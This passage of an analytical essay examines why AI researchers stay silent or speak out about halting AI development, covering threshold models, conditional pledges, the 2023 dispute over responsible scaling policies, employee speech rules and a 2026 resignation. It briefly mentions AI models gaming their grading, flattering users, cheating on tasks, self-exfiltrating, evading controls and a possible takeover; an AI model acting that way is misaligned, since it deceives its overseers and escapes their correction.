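Applying the average rate to every group gives wrong estimates if some groups hold back more than others. Suppose that half of the 100 experts work at AI companies and half elsewhere, with 30 supporters in each half. Ten of the outside supporters speak, but only two of the company staff do. The official correctly believes that a fifth of supporters speak, and applies that rate to both groups. He concludes that all 50 outsiders want a stop and only 10 of the 50 insiders do. His total is right, but he wrongly believes that most of the people closest to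 the technology don't want a stop.

The economist Luca Braghieri studied this problem among students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. They rated their agreement with statements on contested campus topics, such as reparations for slavery. Some were assured of anonymity, while others received hints that fellow participants might see their answers and names. Braghieri (2024), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, found that the second group's answers differed from the first's and were less informative. Orlando, in *Political opinions under pressure*, a summary from Bocconi University, put the loss of information at 30 to 50 percent. A listener could correct for the shading if everyone shaded their answers by the same known amount, but self-described moderates and conservatives shaded theirs much more than liberals did. In an earlier version of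 the paper, Braghieri (2021) asked other students to predict the results. They understood the average shift fairly well, but most did not realise that it depended mainly on political ideology. A senator judging AI researchers has a harder task than these students, who were judging their own classmates.

### Waiting for others to go first

Researchers also draw conclusions from each other's silence. The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for publicly expressing a preference that differs from the one a person would express without social pressure. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes this definition from his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. A researcher who wants a stop but publicly endorses only testing, for fear that her colleagues would think less of her, fits the definition. One who says nothing about policy doesn't quite fit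 it, since she has expressed no preference, but her silence can affect her colleagues in the same way.

Kuran (1989) used the idea in *Sparks and prairie fires* to explain why revolutions surprise people. In his model, each person weighs the rewards of publicly siding with the government or the opposition against the discomfort of misrepresenting their beliefs. The rewards of joining a side grow with its size. A government that most people privately hate can therefore look secure until a small event makes the opposition seem larger, which draws in more people, who in turn draw in others. The CIA concluded in a September 1977 study that the Shah of Iran's position was very secure, but he fell 16 months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that the revolution would succeed.

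In Kuran's model, citizens consider only their comfort and their conscience, and ignore their own effect on the outcome because each is one among millions. Strategically reticent researchers, by contrast, say they hold back because of their effect on the outcome. Many people probably have both motives and can't easily tell them apart. Kuran's examples are also all cases in which a hidden opposition existed. People who keep quiet because they are content don't start surprising revolutions, so these cases can't show how often silence hides dissent.

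Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed how much a group's behavior can depend on one person. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before he will. If 100 researchers all want to call for a stop and have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 speaks first, which prompts the person with threshold 1, and so on until all 100 have spoken. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first researcher would speak, because nobody would be willing to be second. An observer would conclude that everyone in the first group is radical and that all but one person in the second are content, although the groups differ only in one person's threshold.

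This can happen even when thresholds are less evenly spaced. Granovetter also considered thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If their standard deviation, which measures their spread, is 12, the process stops at about 4 people. If it is 13, nearly everyone joins.

Thresholds also depend on whom a person counts. Yudkowsky and Soares spoke out long ago, but a Google DeepMind employee waiting for ten others to do so is probably counting colleagues, or at least people with something similar to lose. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it, and researchers who depend on an employer for a visa are in much the same position as the untenured teachers.

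In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated groups whose members occasionally act before reaching their threshold or fail to act after reaching it. A small amount of this randomness removed most of the sensitivity to one missing person that Granovetter had found. It could also start a cascade in a group that had too few people willing to go first, especially a large group. But the simulated people could withdraw after acting. A researcher cannot easily take back a public call to shut down her company's main product, so she is probably less likely than they were to act early by accident.

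### Conditional pledges

A conditional pledge is a promise to speak or act only if a stated number of people make the same promise. Suppose the researchers in the group that stalled at one voice could secretly promise to speak if at least three of them promised. The person with threshold 0 and the two with threshold 2 could all sign, since each would be speaking with two others. Their three statements would then bring in the person with threshold 3, and eventually everyone. Nobody has to take the risk of going first. Organisers have to choose the number well, because a low one gives signers little protection and a high one may never be reached. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute has offered people the option of signing a joint statement conditionally.

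*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted on the discussion site LessWrong in May 2026, proposed a pledge to stop work rather than to speak. Each signer would promise to stop advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at each frontier laboratory signed. Signers could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The proposed laboratories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. A website would verify signers' names, keep them secret until the condition was met, and publish a running count for each laboratory under a label such as "Org. A".

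The proposal left N and K open, and its author could not run the scheme. The first step would be a survey asking laboratory staff whether they would sign any version, and if not, why. The post compared the idea to the voluntary moratorium on mirror life, in which synthetic biologists stopped work they had pioneered because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

Publishing the number of signers would be informative even if the pledge never took effect, because promising to stop work is riskier than signing a letter. But that risk would also deter signers. Someone on an H-1B visa, for example, has 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job. The author knew of no risk-free way to verify that a signer works at a laboratory without the employer finding out. Requiring N signers at *every* laboratory would reassure people that they won't simply hand the lead to a rival, but it would let the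 most reluctant workforce block everyone else. The author thought Chinese researchers might face consequences beyond losing their jobs, and asked whether a pledge that excluded those researchers would be worthwhile.

One commenter doubted that a walkout would slow development much if progress depends more on computing power and data than on researchers. The author replied that laboratories still needed their researchers, but that it might soon be too late for a walkout to have a major effect. A pledge only to speak would avoid that problem and require less sacrifice from signers, but it would be weaker evidence of their conviction.

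### Spending political capital

So far G has been positive, but a statement can also do harm. One signatory of the 2023 pause letter later called it a bit premature, and worried that calling for a pause early is crying wolf and uses up political will that a later call might need. People who brief lawmakers in Washington have also complained about newcomers who discredit an idea by presenting it badly.

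Suppose that calling for a halt now has a 2 percent chance of success, and that waiting for a better moment has a 20 percent chance. If a failed early call cuts the later chance to 15 percent, speaking now lowers the overall chance to about 17 percent. If it raises the later chance to 25 percent by making the idea familiar, the overall chance rises to about 26 percent. The answer depends mostly on whether early calls make later ones easier or harder, and little on the immediate odds. Waiting also achieves nothing if the better moment never comes.

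Peter Wildeford's *You have a set amount of “weirdness points”. Spend them wisely* (2014) is a popular account of the budgeting view. He argued that people take someone less seriously with each strange opinion, so an advocate should pick a few and otherwise support more normal policies that are almost as good. He considered the evidence for this weak. Commenters objected that the budget isn't fixed, and that unorthodox opinions attract some influential listeners. Wildeford also recommended making a large request before a smaller one, which is a reason to mention a halt before asking for a testing law. In 2022 he wrote that readers had taken the essay more seriously than he wanted, and that the effective altruism movement was now established enough to be weird. He credited weirdness with drawing attention to neglected subjects such as AI risk.

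### Dividing the work

If bluntness and tact are both useful, different people can specialise in each. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher outside the AI companies, describes himself as a moderate, as opposed to the radicals who campaign for drastic change. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025), he called radical activism promising but warned that it can damage activists' judgement. He thought that working inside AI companies carries substantial risks of the same kind, and he did not claim that these points prove the moderates' strategy right.

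Social scientists have run experiments on whether radical groups help moderate ones. Radicals could help moderates in two ways. An official who has just heard someone ask for a worldwide halt may find a testing law reasonable by comparison, and he will find it just as reasonable after learning that its advocate also wants a halt. Or he may support the law because he thinks its advocate rejects the radicals' goal. If she actually shares that goal, her influence depends on his mistake.

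A division of labour also distorts the count of experts who support a stop. Suppose that 12 of the 60 supporters campaign for a stop and the other 48 negotiate over testing laws. An official who mistakes the negotiators for opponents of a stop will count 12 in favour and 48 against. The negotiators could prevent this by stating once, on the record, that they support a stop. Lawyers divide roles without misleading a court because everyone knows that a lawyer argues for a client.

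### When silent experts disagree

Every example so far has assumed that silent supporters exist. But if 12 people speak out, there could be 60 supporters of whom a fifth speak, or only 12 who all do, and reasoning about silence can't show which is true. Laboratory staff may also include fewer supporters than the field as a whole, since people who want a stop have a reason to avoid or leave such jobs. Opponents of a stop can hold back too, especially in organisations whose founders want one. An official who corrected only for quiet supporters would then overestimate support.

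Speaking out can mislead observers, just as silence can. In Granovetter's first group of 100, half the members would not speak until at least 50 others had. If all 100 call for a stop, an observer could easily overestimate how strongly most of them feel. Granovetter also treated people's preferences as fixed, but researchers who hear respected colleagues call for a stop may change their minds, for good reasons or out of deference.

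The May 2026 pledge proposal suggested that even a pledge that never took effect would be useful, because it would show that researchers are reluctant to act and so weaken the case for letting the industry regulate itself. Few signatures could also mean that most researchers think AI's benefits outweigh its risks. The proposed survey would help distinguish these explanations if it asked people whether they wanted a halt before asking what it would take for them to join one.

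## The 2023 dispute over scaling policies

In October 2023, Leahy and Gabe said they knew many people who wanted to stop AI but kept quiet about it, and they criticised several supporters of responsible scaling policies by name. Most of those supporters had already written about pausing or soon did, so readers can check much of the charge against what they wrote.

### The charge and the evidence for it

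On 24 October 2023, Leahy and Gabriel Alfour ("Gabe"), his colleague at the AI company Conjecture, published *Lying Is Cowardice, Not Strategy*. They wrote that many people in AI safety believed a saner world would already have stopped all progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. According to Leahy and Alfour, these people also believed that without a stop there was more than a 10 percent chance that everyone would die. Because these people publicly praised RSPs instead, the two wrote, listeners had told them many times that they were a minority voice and that most of the community saw an acceptable way to continue scaling.

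Their evidence was a large number of conversations with safety researchers, investors, business peers and politicians. They gave no count and did not name the people who had confided in them. Naming them would presumably have broken confidences.

If Leahy and Gabe reported these conversations honestly, some people did reason this way. The conversations can't show how many, because campaigners for a stop don't talk to a random sample of the field. People may also exaggerate their agreement when a campaigner presses them in private, just as they may hide it in public. The conversations also aren't evidence about the supporters whom the post criticised by name. Leahy and Gabe called the silence of Paul Christiano, who did much of the thinking behind RSPs, the "loudest", but they didn't say he had privately told them he wanted a stop.

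Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research who is friendly with many of the people criticized, made a similar objection. Leahy and Gabe had written that most people fumbled when challenged. Greenblatt predicted that Christiano, Open Philanthropy and the others they had named would have a reasonable answer, and he thought the post conflated two groups.

The charge does not fit Amodei well, because he openly opposed a pause. On a podcast on 6 October, he expressed some sympathy for people who found the technology frightening, but said that stopping, either indefinitely or for a set period, did not make much sense to him. Leahy and Gabe also wrote that many heads of AI companies privately favour a stop, but did not name them.

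### What the accused had written

Leahy and Gabe said that anyone who wanted a stop could easily prove them wrong by saying so in public. The same day, *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023) appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. Christiano had written the post the week before, after several people asked for his views. He wrote that in an ideal world the safest action would be "pausing immediately until we were better prepared". He thought that even very good RSPs would leave considerable risk, and that a durable, global and enforced pause that also covered hardware "would reduce risk further". He did not want such a pause to be the only option, because it would be costly and politically difficult. He thought the current danger was low enough for companies to continue if they had a good plan for detecting and responding to greater danger.

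Christiano was less sure about a pause confined to large training runs in the West. Chips would keep accumulating, so progress could be faster once the pause ended, and some development would move to countries with laxer rules. In a reply to the accusation, he said he didn't think he had ever hidden his views. He often pointed out that the risk would be lower if the world could coordinate to build AI later and more slowly.

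Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy came closest to the belief that Leahy and Gabe described. In *We're not ready*, posted around the same time, one section heading begins "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now". He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at 10 to 90 percent if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon and on roughly the current path. His ideal pause would cover general improvements in AI capabilities, the most useful chips and the algorithms behind both bigger and better models. It would end only when developers could show how to go further with negligible catastrophic risk, and he thought the world might spend decades paused or moving in small steps between pauses.

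Karnofsky did not campaign for this, because he feared getting a partial version. One country might pause while researchers moved to another, or a ban might cover training runs but not work on better algorithms, so that progress jumped when the ban ended. He thought a law halting training runs above the current scale would probably be good, even without international enforcement, but that an executive order that the next president might cancel would be bad. He held both opinions with little confidence.

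He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He said he had spent several months helping to get RSPs adopted before people persuaded him to be explicit about a pause. He worried that others could mistake his lack of advocacy for opposition to outcomes he supported, much the same concern that Leahy and Gabe had.

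Evan Hubinger had published his views ten days before the accusation. He was an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's RSP and had earlier spent three years at MIRI. In *RSPs are pauses done right* he praised campaigners for building public support but said they had no coherent policy. He argued that anyone who wanted a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should press for companies to write that condition into an RSP. He wrote that he sympathised with those who wanted an outright stop but did not think it "(yet) realistic". He thought the best route to one would still be an RSP, with thresholds that were essentially impossible to meet.

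*Responsible scaling practices*, which introduced most readers to RSPs, is the document that least supports the defence. It was published by ARC Evals, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and was then part of Christiano's Alignment Research Center. The group is now independent and called METR. The document described RSPs as "a pragmatic middle ground" between people who sought moratoriums and people who thought it too early to worry. Its summary of the case for RSPs did not mention that some of the people behind the idea thought a global pause would be safer.

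Two days after the accusation, ARC Evals changed the page. It replaced "A pragmatic middle ground" with "Broad appeal". It had claimed that RSPs were among the most promising ways to prevent catastrophe, and now claimed that good ones would significantly reduce risk compared with business as usual. In the revised version, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the group added that voluntary commitments would not be enough and that it did not intend them to replace regulation. A footnote explained that readers had worried the page could be misread as saying that RSPs were a good substitute for regulation, or that conditional pauses were a good substitute for an immediate pause "if it could be achieved globally and ...". The footnote also said that staff views varied, and linked to those of Christiano and Beth Barnes.

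| Author | Date in 2023 | Position on a global pause or stop | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals, original page | 26 September | Gives no view of its own, and places RSPs between those who want a moratorium and those who are unworried | Summary of the case for RSPs |
| Hubinger | 14 October | Sympathises with a stop but calls it unrealistic for now | Section comparing RSPs with pauses |
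| Christiano | 24 October | An enforced global pause would reduce risk further than RSPs | Last point of the opening summary, and a section of its own |
| ARC Evals, revised page | 26 October | Does not want readers to think conditional pauses a good substitute for a reliable global one | Footnote |
| Karnofsky | Around the same time | Would pause now if the decision were his | Section heading |

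### Replies in the forum threads

Greenblatt denied that the accused held the belief at all, at least as Leahy and Gabe had worded it. He thought that RSPs which a regulator required and enforced could cut the risk of catastrophe below 5 percent, partly by halting development where that proved necessary. If so, a stop was not the only way to get below 10 percent. He later gave some rough figures, warning that he had not considered them carefully:

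- 35 percent risk overall;
- 25 percent if an American executive order paused scaling in 2024;
- 5 percent if a good regulator began enforcing something like RSPs that year;
- 3 percent if strong international coordination paused all AI progress for ten years or more, beginning with hardware.

On these figures, a worldwide pause is the safest course, but only by two percentage points, and the kind of pause a president could order alone achieves much less than regulation. Someone with these views could endorse RSPs enthusiastically and conceal very little. The objection is weaker for Karnofsky, who put the risk above 10 percent and wanted a global pause, and for Christiano, who thought very good RSPs might cut the risk tenfold if there were also international regulation. Christiano conceded that it would be reasonable to call the remaining 1 percent chance of extinction irresponsible, and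 he doubted whether "responsible scaling" was the right name.

A critic asked Greenblatt why he expected RSPs to trigger a halt. The critic argued that unless every company had accepted the same objective tests, a company that ran into danger could always say that pausing alone would not help. The critic also thought that everyone might die before the need to stop became clear. The 5 percent figure depends on the regulator solving both problems.

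Another defence of second-best advocacy came from Greenblatt, who argued that people who campaign for partial cuts in nuclear weapons aren't lying when they fail to add that world peace would be better. He admitted that the comparison is imperfect, because everyone knows that arms negotiators would like peace, while fewer people know what RSP supporters would like. He also argued that calling something a pragmatic middle ground doesn't imply that nothing better exists. A critic replied that the phrase still suggested a pause wasn't worth discussing. Greenblatt retreated slightly, saying that it did not *strongly* imply this and that ARC Evals should have noted that its conclusion was not obvious. He agreed that people would often do well to state their ideal policy, but he did not want a norm that punished them for leaving it out.

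Another commenter wanted scientists to state the danger but not to endorse a halt. The commenter argued that public warnings from climate scientists had helped their cause. Pressure on scientists to endorse degrowth, the deliberate shrinking of economies, had substantially hurt it, in the commenter's view, even though a magic button that halved consumption would probably solve climate change. The commenter gave no evidence for either effect. The comparison also assumes that AI has some equivalent of clean energy, a less painful remedy that could solve most of the problem. Supporters of RSPs think enforced safety standards could be that remedy, but Leahy and Gabe do not. The commenter thought a generic pause would be bad policy, so was not hiding support for one. Someone else suggested a more modest sentence, "ideally, we'd stop all AI progress", which states a preference without recommending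 a law.

One participant did what Leahy and Gabe had asked, saying that if given a magic button that would stop all progress towards AGI for 50 years, they would "absolutely press that button". But this person did not think it very important to make everyone say so. Such a button would avoid the problems of enforcement and foreign rivals that made Karnofsky hesitate, so someone could press it and still oppose every pause that a legislature is likely to enact.

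The thread also contained one piece of publicly verifiable evidence, an exchange at a Senate hearing in May 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman that he had called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then turned to its effect on jobs, and Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman had not said what his worst fear was. When a senator asked again, Altman said that the industry might cause significant harm to the world. The commenter who described the exchange called this a lie of omission. The example supports the claim that company leaders softened their views before lawmakers, but it concerned the danger of AI, not whether to stop building it.

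Some participants thought the campaign was discouraging candor. Amodei had spoken more openly about the risk than most heads of laboratories, suggesting on a podcast that the chance of catastrophe was between 10 and 25 percent, and critics then used his words against Anthropic's RSP. One participant warned that this gave other company heads a reason to stay vague. Another replied that leaders owe the public their estimates on a matter this important, however opponents use them. If critics attack open speakers harder than silent ones, leaders have less reason to speak openly, which works against what Leahy and Gabe wanted.

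### How much of the charge holds up

Leahy and Gabe were right about what some prominent supporters of RSPs believed. Karnofsky would have paused AI development worldwide, Christiano thought that pausing was the safest course in an ideal world, and neither thought RSPs were sufficient. The evidence that they hid these beliefs is much weaker. Christiano had written his post before the accusation appeared, and Karnofsky, after supporting RSPs for months without explanation, described his views at length. Hubinger had already written that he thought a stop was unrealistic.

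The best-supported part of the charge is that people stated milder beliefs "more saliently" than the ones they held. Legislators and journalists were more likely to read ARC Evals' page or a company's RSP than a personal post on a discussion site, and the original page had nothing to correct the impression that RSPs were what careful people wanted. One critic asked ARC Evals to state its preference for a halt, if it had one, in its post, and wanted the same sentence in every RSP and regulatory proposal, so that everyone with influence over policy would know that supporters considered a halt ideal and doubted only whether it was achievable. Another critic asked Karnofsky to put his statement about pausing at the top of ARC Evals' page. After the revision, the page linked to Christiano's opinion only in a footnote.

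It is harder to tell whether this misled anyone. Leahy and Gabe are the only source for the claim that officials and investors dismissed campaigners as a minority. The footnote shows that readers worried about the misreading, but it does not show that policymakers made it. Akash Wasil, who wanted stronger demands than RSPs, feared that policymakers would come away with too favourable an impression, but was not convinced that supporters were deliberately trying to dilute the debate.

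The post's least supported claim is about motive, "lying for personal gain". Greenblatt objected that Leahy and Gabe assumed, without giving evidence, that people were seeking power. Hubinger and Karnofsky had disclosed their ties to Anthropic. Those ties are a reason to be cautious about their confidence in RSPs, but they don't show that either man believed otherwise. In early November, the LessWrong users habryka and OliviaJ discussed the quarrel in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*. OliviaJ, who had worked at Conjecture for about half a year, agreed that people who leave beliefs unstated make honesty harder for others, but thought it was wrong to call them liars and cowards.

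Alfour defended the wording in a follow-up post, *On lies and liars*, and expressed disappointment with readers who had replied that lies of omission are not lies.

### What became of the policies and the people

Hubinger's case for RSPs depended on companies promising to stop scaling when their models reached dangerous capabilities, and on governments then making those promises compulsory. Researchers would then have to learn to verify a model's safety by understanding its internal workings. If they could not do this before models became capable of taking over, scaling would have to stop until they could.

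At the start of 2025, a commenter looking back at the post thought the plan had become less plausible. The commenter saw no likely way for 80 percent of companies to adopt reasonable RSPs in time, and doubted that the United States would make them law. Anthropic had still not written requirements for ASL-4, the level of its policy meant for much more dangerous models. The commenter also thought Hubinger should have said outright that voluntary policies were unlikely to make companies pause on their own. Hubinger answered that government action was the second step of his story.

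Anthropic later set the ASL-4 thresholds. Hubinger, by then its head of alignment stress-testing, said the company had tested its model Claude Opus 4 against two of them before release, one for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and one for automated AI research. It found the model below both.

Even a model above a threshold would not necessarily have halted development. METR had suggested in 2023 that companies leave themselves an exception. A developer might in some scenarios continue if it thought that its rivals' scaling posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. The exception required the kind of bluntness that Leahy and Gabe were asking for, but only once the danger was immediate. In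 November 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to a delay of 14 days per model, whereas Karnofsky had contemplated decades of pauses and small steps.

At ControlAI, a group that works to prevent superintelligence, Alfour later devised a campaign to tell lawmakers about the risk of extinction. His explanation of the problem has changed since 2023. According to Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, most of the public and most policymakers have never heard of the danger. He thinks policy organisations wrongly treat persuasion as the obstacle, and so worry too much about respectability and the Overton window.

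Christiano has become more alarmed in public. In November 2026, Forbes Australia reported, he said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He was concerned that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. In 2023 he had thought a global pause unlikely without much clearer evidence of serious risk. Someone who already considered an immediate pause the safest course in an ideal world would have more reason to want one after reaching that forecast. But the forecast is about danger, and it would be a guess to conclude from it that Christiano now wants governments to stop AI development.

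## What laboratory employees say and are free to say

Neither Christiano nor Karnofsky worked for an AI company when they published their views on a pause in 2023. Company employees have more to lose by speaking publicly, but in 2025 Bagiński and Buteau asked those who would prefer a ban to say so, without insisting that anyone resign. Their post addressed people who had joined a laboratory to reduce the danger from AI and who thought the race between laboratories was unacceptably likely to end in human extinction or disempowerment.

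### Saying it while staying in the job

Bagiński and Buteau called a coordinated halt "plan A" and efforts to make the current race slightly safer "plan B". They saw no contradiction in working on plan B while telling everyone that plan A would be better. They compared this to the Cold War, when the United States kept building warheads while many Americans said they wanted reductions on both sides. An employee could likewise say that she would compete hard until the world agreed to stop, and that she hoped it would. They thought colleagues might even respect this, since she would be asking her company to stop only if its rivals did too.

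They gave several reasons why silence does harm. Nobody can coordinate on a halt without knowing that others want one. A quiet employee is also hard to tell apart from someone who took the job for the salary and repeats the right phrases about safety, but if she takes a risk to speak publicly, that is evidence that she means what she says. Finally, they worried that the job could lead her to make one compromise after another, each of which looks reasonable at the time, until she is staying only because a worse person might replace her.

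Buteau merged several private conversations with friends at the laboratories into one anonymous dialogue. The friend won't say publicly that an international agreement would be better, because he would lose face with his colleagues and perhaps lose his job. Buteau replies that calling for rules on every company is more loyal than pressing one's own employer to accept them alone. The friend agrees with the logic but says that "the vibes are all wrong".

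Bagiński and Buteau's most contentious proposal was that people worried about AI should praise those who join laboratories and speak out, and be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who join and say nothing. One commenter called this a threat by proxy. Another predicted that people would face pressure to make statements more extreme than their beliefs. Buteau compared the norm to the dirty looks a conference guest gets for taking all the pizza, and said that he and Bagiński had never wanted anyone to profess a view they did not hold. But silent employees who oppose a ban would also fall under suspicion unless they stated their opposition. And if people call for a ban partly to avoid suspicion, officials learn less from their statements.

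### Nanda's refusal and Soares's reply

Nanda rejected the post's advice for himself. He expected a public statement either to go unnoticed and achieve nothing, or to annoy colleagues who worried about the trouble it could cause. He didn't expect the company to fire anyone for a single remark, since that would create a martyr. But he was concerned that senior managers would begin to see safety researchers as "radical troublemakers" and listen to them less when deciding how to train or release models. He thought this had already happened to some extent at OpenAI after several waves of safety staff left.

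Nanda also explained how companies control interviews. Communications departments often demand the right to edit a podcast before its release, and hosts who want other guests from the same company have a reason to agree. Researchers can say alarming things in jargon that makes a poor headline, such as "self-exfiltration" for a model escaping from a data centre. Giving interviews without permission is much more serious than posting something provocative on social media. Nanda thought a company might dismiss someone who repeatedly went against instructions by going on prominent podcasts to say inflammatory things, and considered that reasonable.

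Soares accepted that a company could object to a researcher who spent two hours on each podcast denouncing the industry. But if a company withdrew a researcher's permission to discuss her research because she had said in passing that stopping would be better, he thought she should consider leaving and saying publicly why. He expected such a departure to make news and make it easier for others to speak, citing Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024.

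Before that, she could challenge the first warning. Soares thought a company like Google might issue one out of bureaucratic habit, treating her remark like an employee's complaint about the climate impact of data centres. She could explain that her case is different because companies cite alignment research as a reason to let them continue. The company might relent, and if it didn't, she would learn something about her employer.

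Nanda thought Soares was inferring too much from a press policy. Large companies consist of many groups with different goals, and the people who approve interviews do not decide how to train models. He also doubted that policymakers would notice if alignment researchers resigned together. Much ordinary work on commercial models, such as stopping them from flattering users or cheating on tasks, could pass for alignment research, and most of the people doing it would stay.

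The two men agreed on more than their positions suggest. Nanda favoured internal memos and sharing alarming examples in company channels, and Soares thought that for a low-profile researcher, sincere attempts to change a laboratory's culture from within were probably better than public statements. They disagreed about interviews. Nanda called them a small fraction of his impact, while Soares thought cheerful technical interviews give the public the impression that scientists have the situation under control.

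Nanda has firsthand knowledge of one large company, and Soares has none. But employees can also overestimate the danger of speaking publicly. A commenter who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind recalled "a vague miasma of fear" about doing so, especially at OpenAI, although in hindsight there was often nothing specific to fear. The commenter had been afraid of angering people enough to get fired, even while roughly indifferent about leaving.

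### Who asked for a moratorium in 2025

In the comments, a few people did what the post asked. The Anthropic employee who favoured a moratorium of a few decades called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless". The employee regularly said such things inside Anthropic without much social penalty, but did not expect that to be true elsewhere. They also worked on making Anthropic's models more capable, because they thought it was good for the company to have more influence. They would probably quit if large fractions of the staff at other laboratories felt the same way.

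Another participant supported "some form of global ban or pause" and had said so in many conversations but, as far as they could remember, never in public writing. The post drew out a view the participant already held, as its writers had hoped. A third supported an AGI ban of ten years or more if magic could enforce it, but found it hard to picture governments enforcing one.

Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that racing to build superintelligence before people know how to make it safe "seems really bad" and that he wished the world could coordinate to avoid it. Many readers took this as an example of what the authors wanted. Nanda thought it was much weaker than that, since even someone who expected researchers to solve the problem in time could agree with it. Others replied that, in context, Gao was plainly objecting to the present race. Nanda knew that Gao's views were stronger, so Nanda and the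 others disagreed about how a stranger would understand the sentence.

Some employees rejected a halt just as openly. Besides the OpenAI employee who opposed a pause, one commenter disagreed with much of the post and opposed both a ban and a pause. The commenter still supported Gao in speaking his mind and wanted OpenAI and other laboratories to have a culture in which employees could do so. Opponents of a halt can defend the freedom of colleagues to call for one, though a comment thread on a site full of people worried about AI can't show how many would.

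### Contracts, press rules and the law

Confidentiality agreements cover what employees learn at work, such as the results of unpublished tests. An employee who says she would prefer a halt to AI development reveals none of this, but the evidence that would persuade an official is often confidential. Non-disparagement terms are more restrictive because they forbid criticism even when it discloses nothing confidential.

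In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and not to mention the promise, or risk losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo had refused to sign, risking shares he estimated at 85 percent of his family's net worth. Altman wrote that he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released them from the promise unless it was mutual.

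The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Nanda signed under his own name. Six people signed anonymously, four of whom still worked at OpenAI. The signatories asked companies to:

- stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
- create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
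- support a culture of open criticism;
- refrain from retaliating against people who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws focus on illegal conduct and much of what worried them was legal.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of frontier models from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers with power to act. It covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. That should include many alignment researchers, but perhaps not someone like Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Large developers must also run an anonymous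 reporting channel. The law doesn't protect disclosures to journalists. Nor does it protect an employee for saying only that governments should halt AI, because that doesn't report a specific danger.

An older California law may better protect someone who wants to express that belief. The state's Labor Code bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities, and the California Supreme Court held in 1979 that these activities include promoting a cause. A researcher who campaigns for a ban at the weekend has a better claim to this protection than one who discusses her company's work on a podcast. The law probably doesn't protect staff in DeepMind's London office.

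Since Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, American securities law has also applied to what its employees say. Under Regulation FD, senior officials of a listed company, and employees who regularly deal with investors, may not give investors important information before the public has it. An employee who reveals that an unreleased model has evaded its controls might now also affect the share price, so the company has another reason to police disclosures. Securities rules also forbid companies to stop anyone from reporting possible violations to the regulator. None of this restricts employees from giving an opinion about whether the world should stop developing AI.

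The listing might make alarming language safer for staff. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic planned to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* (2026). A company would find it awkward to punish an employee for repeating its own warning to shareholders. But many employees hold shares, and a worldwide halt would probably make those shares worth much less.

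### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had left Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he thought their safety work was inadequate given the competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. He said that researchers who see the hazards continue because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop. Chivers (2026) reports in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* that he also said Anthropic was racing to reach superintelligence first because it believed it was the only responsible laboratory.

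Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). By 13 September the count was 169 million, 28 times the figure for Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI, as the blogger paddo (2026) calculated in *I Agree With Jacob*. Coxon then told the BBC that failing to slow down soon carried "a strong chance" of ending humanity in the near term, and that the people still at the laboratories were frightened, as The News International reported in *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026).

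Coxon wrote in his posts that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", while he heard the same people express fear in private. He named none of them, so readers have to take his word for it, as they did with Leahy and Gabe's private conversations in 2023. The fear of AI he described also doesn't show that these people secretly favour a halt.

His own position also stopped short of one. He thought going slower could reduce the risk to zero but would require "radical action", according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), a digest of a CNN report and Coxon's later posts. He disagreed with Anthropic's leaders specifically over whether the United States and China could ever negotiate an alternative to their race. This resembles the dispute between Soares and Nanda, in which both sides also think the race is dangerous but differ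 over whether anyone can end it.

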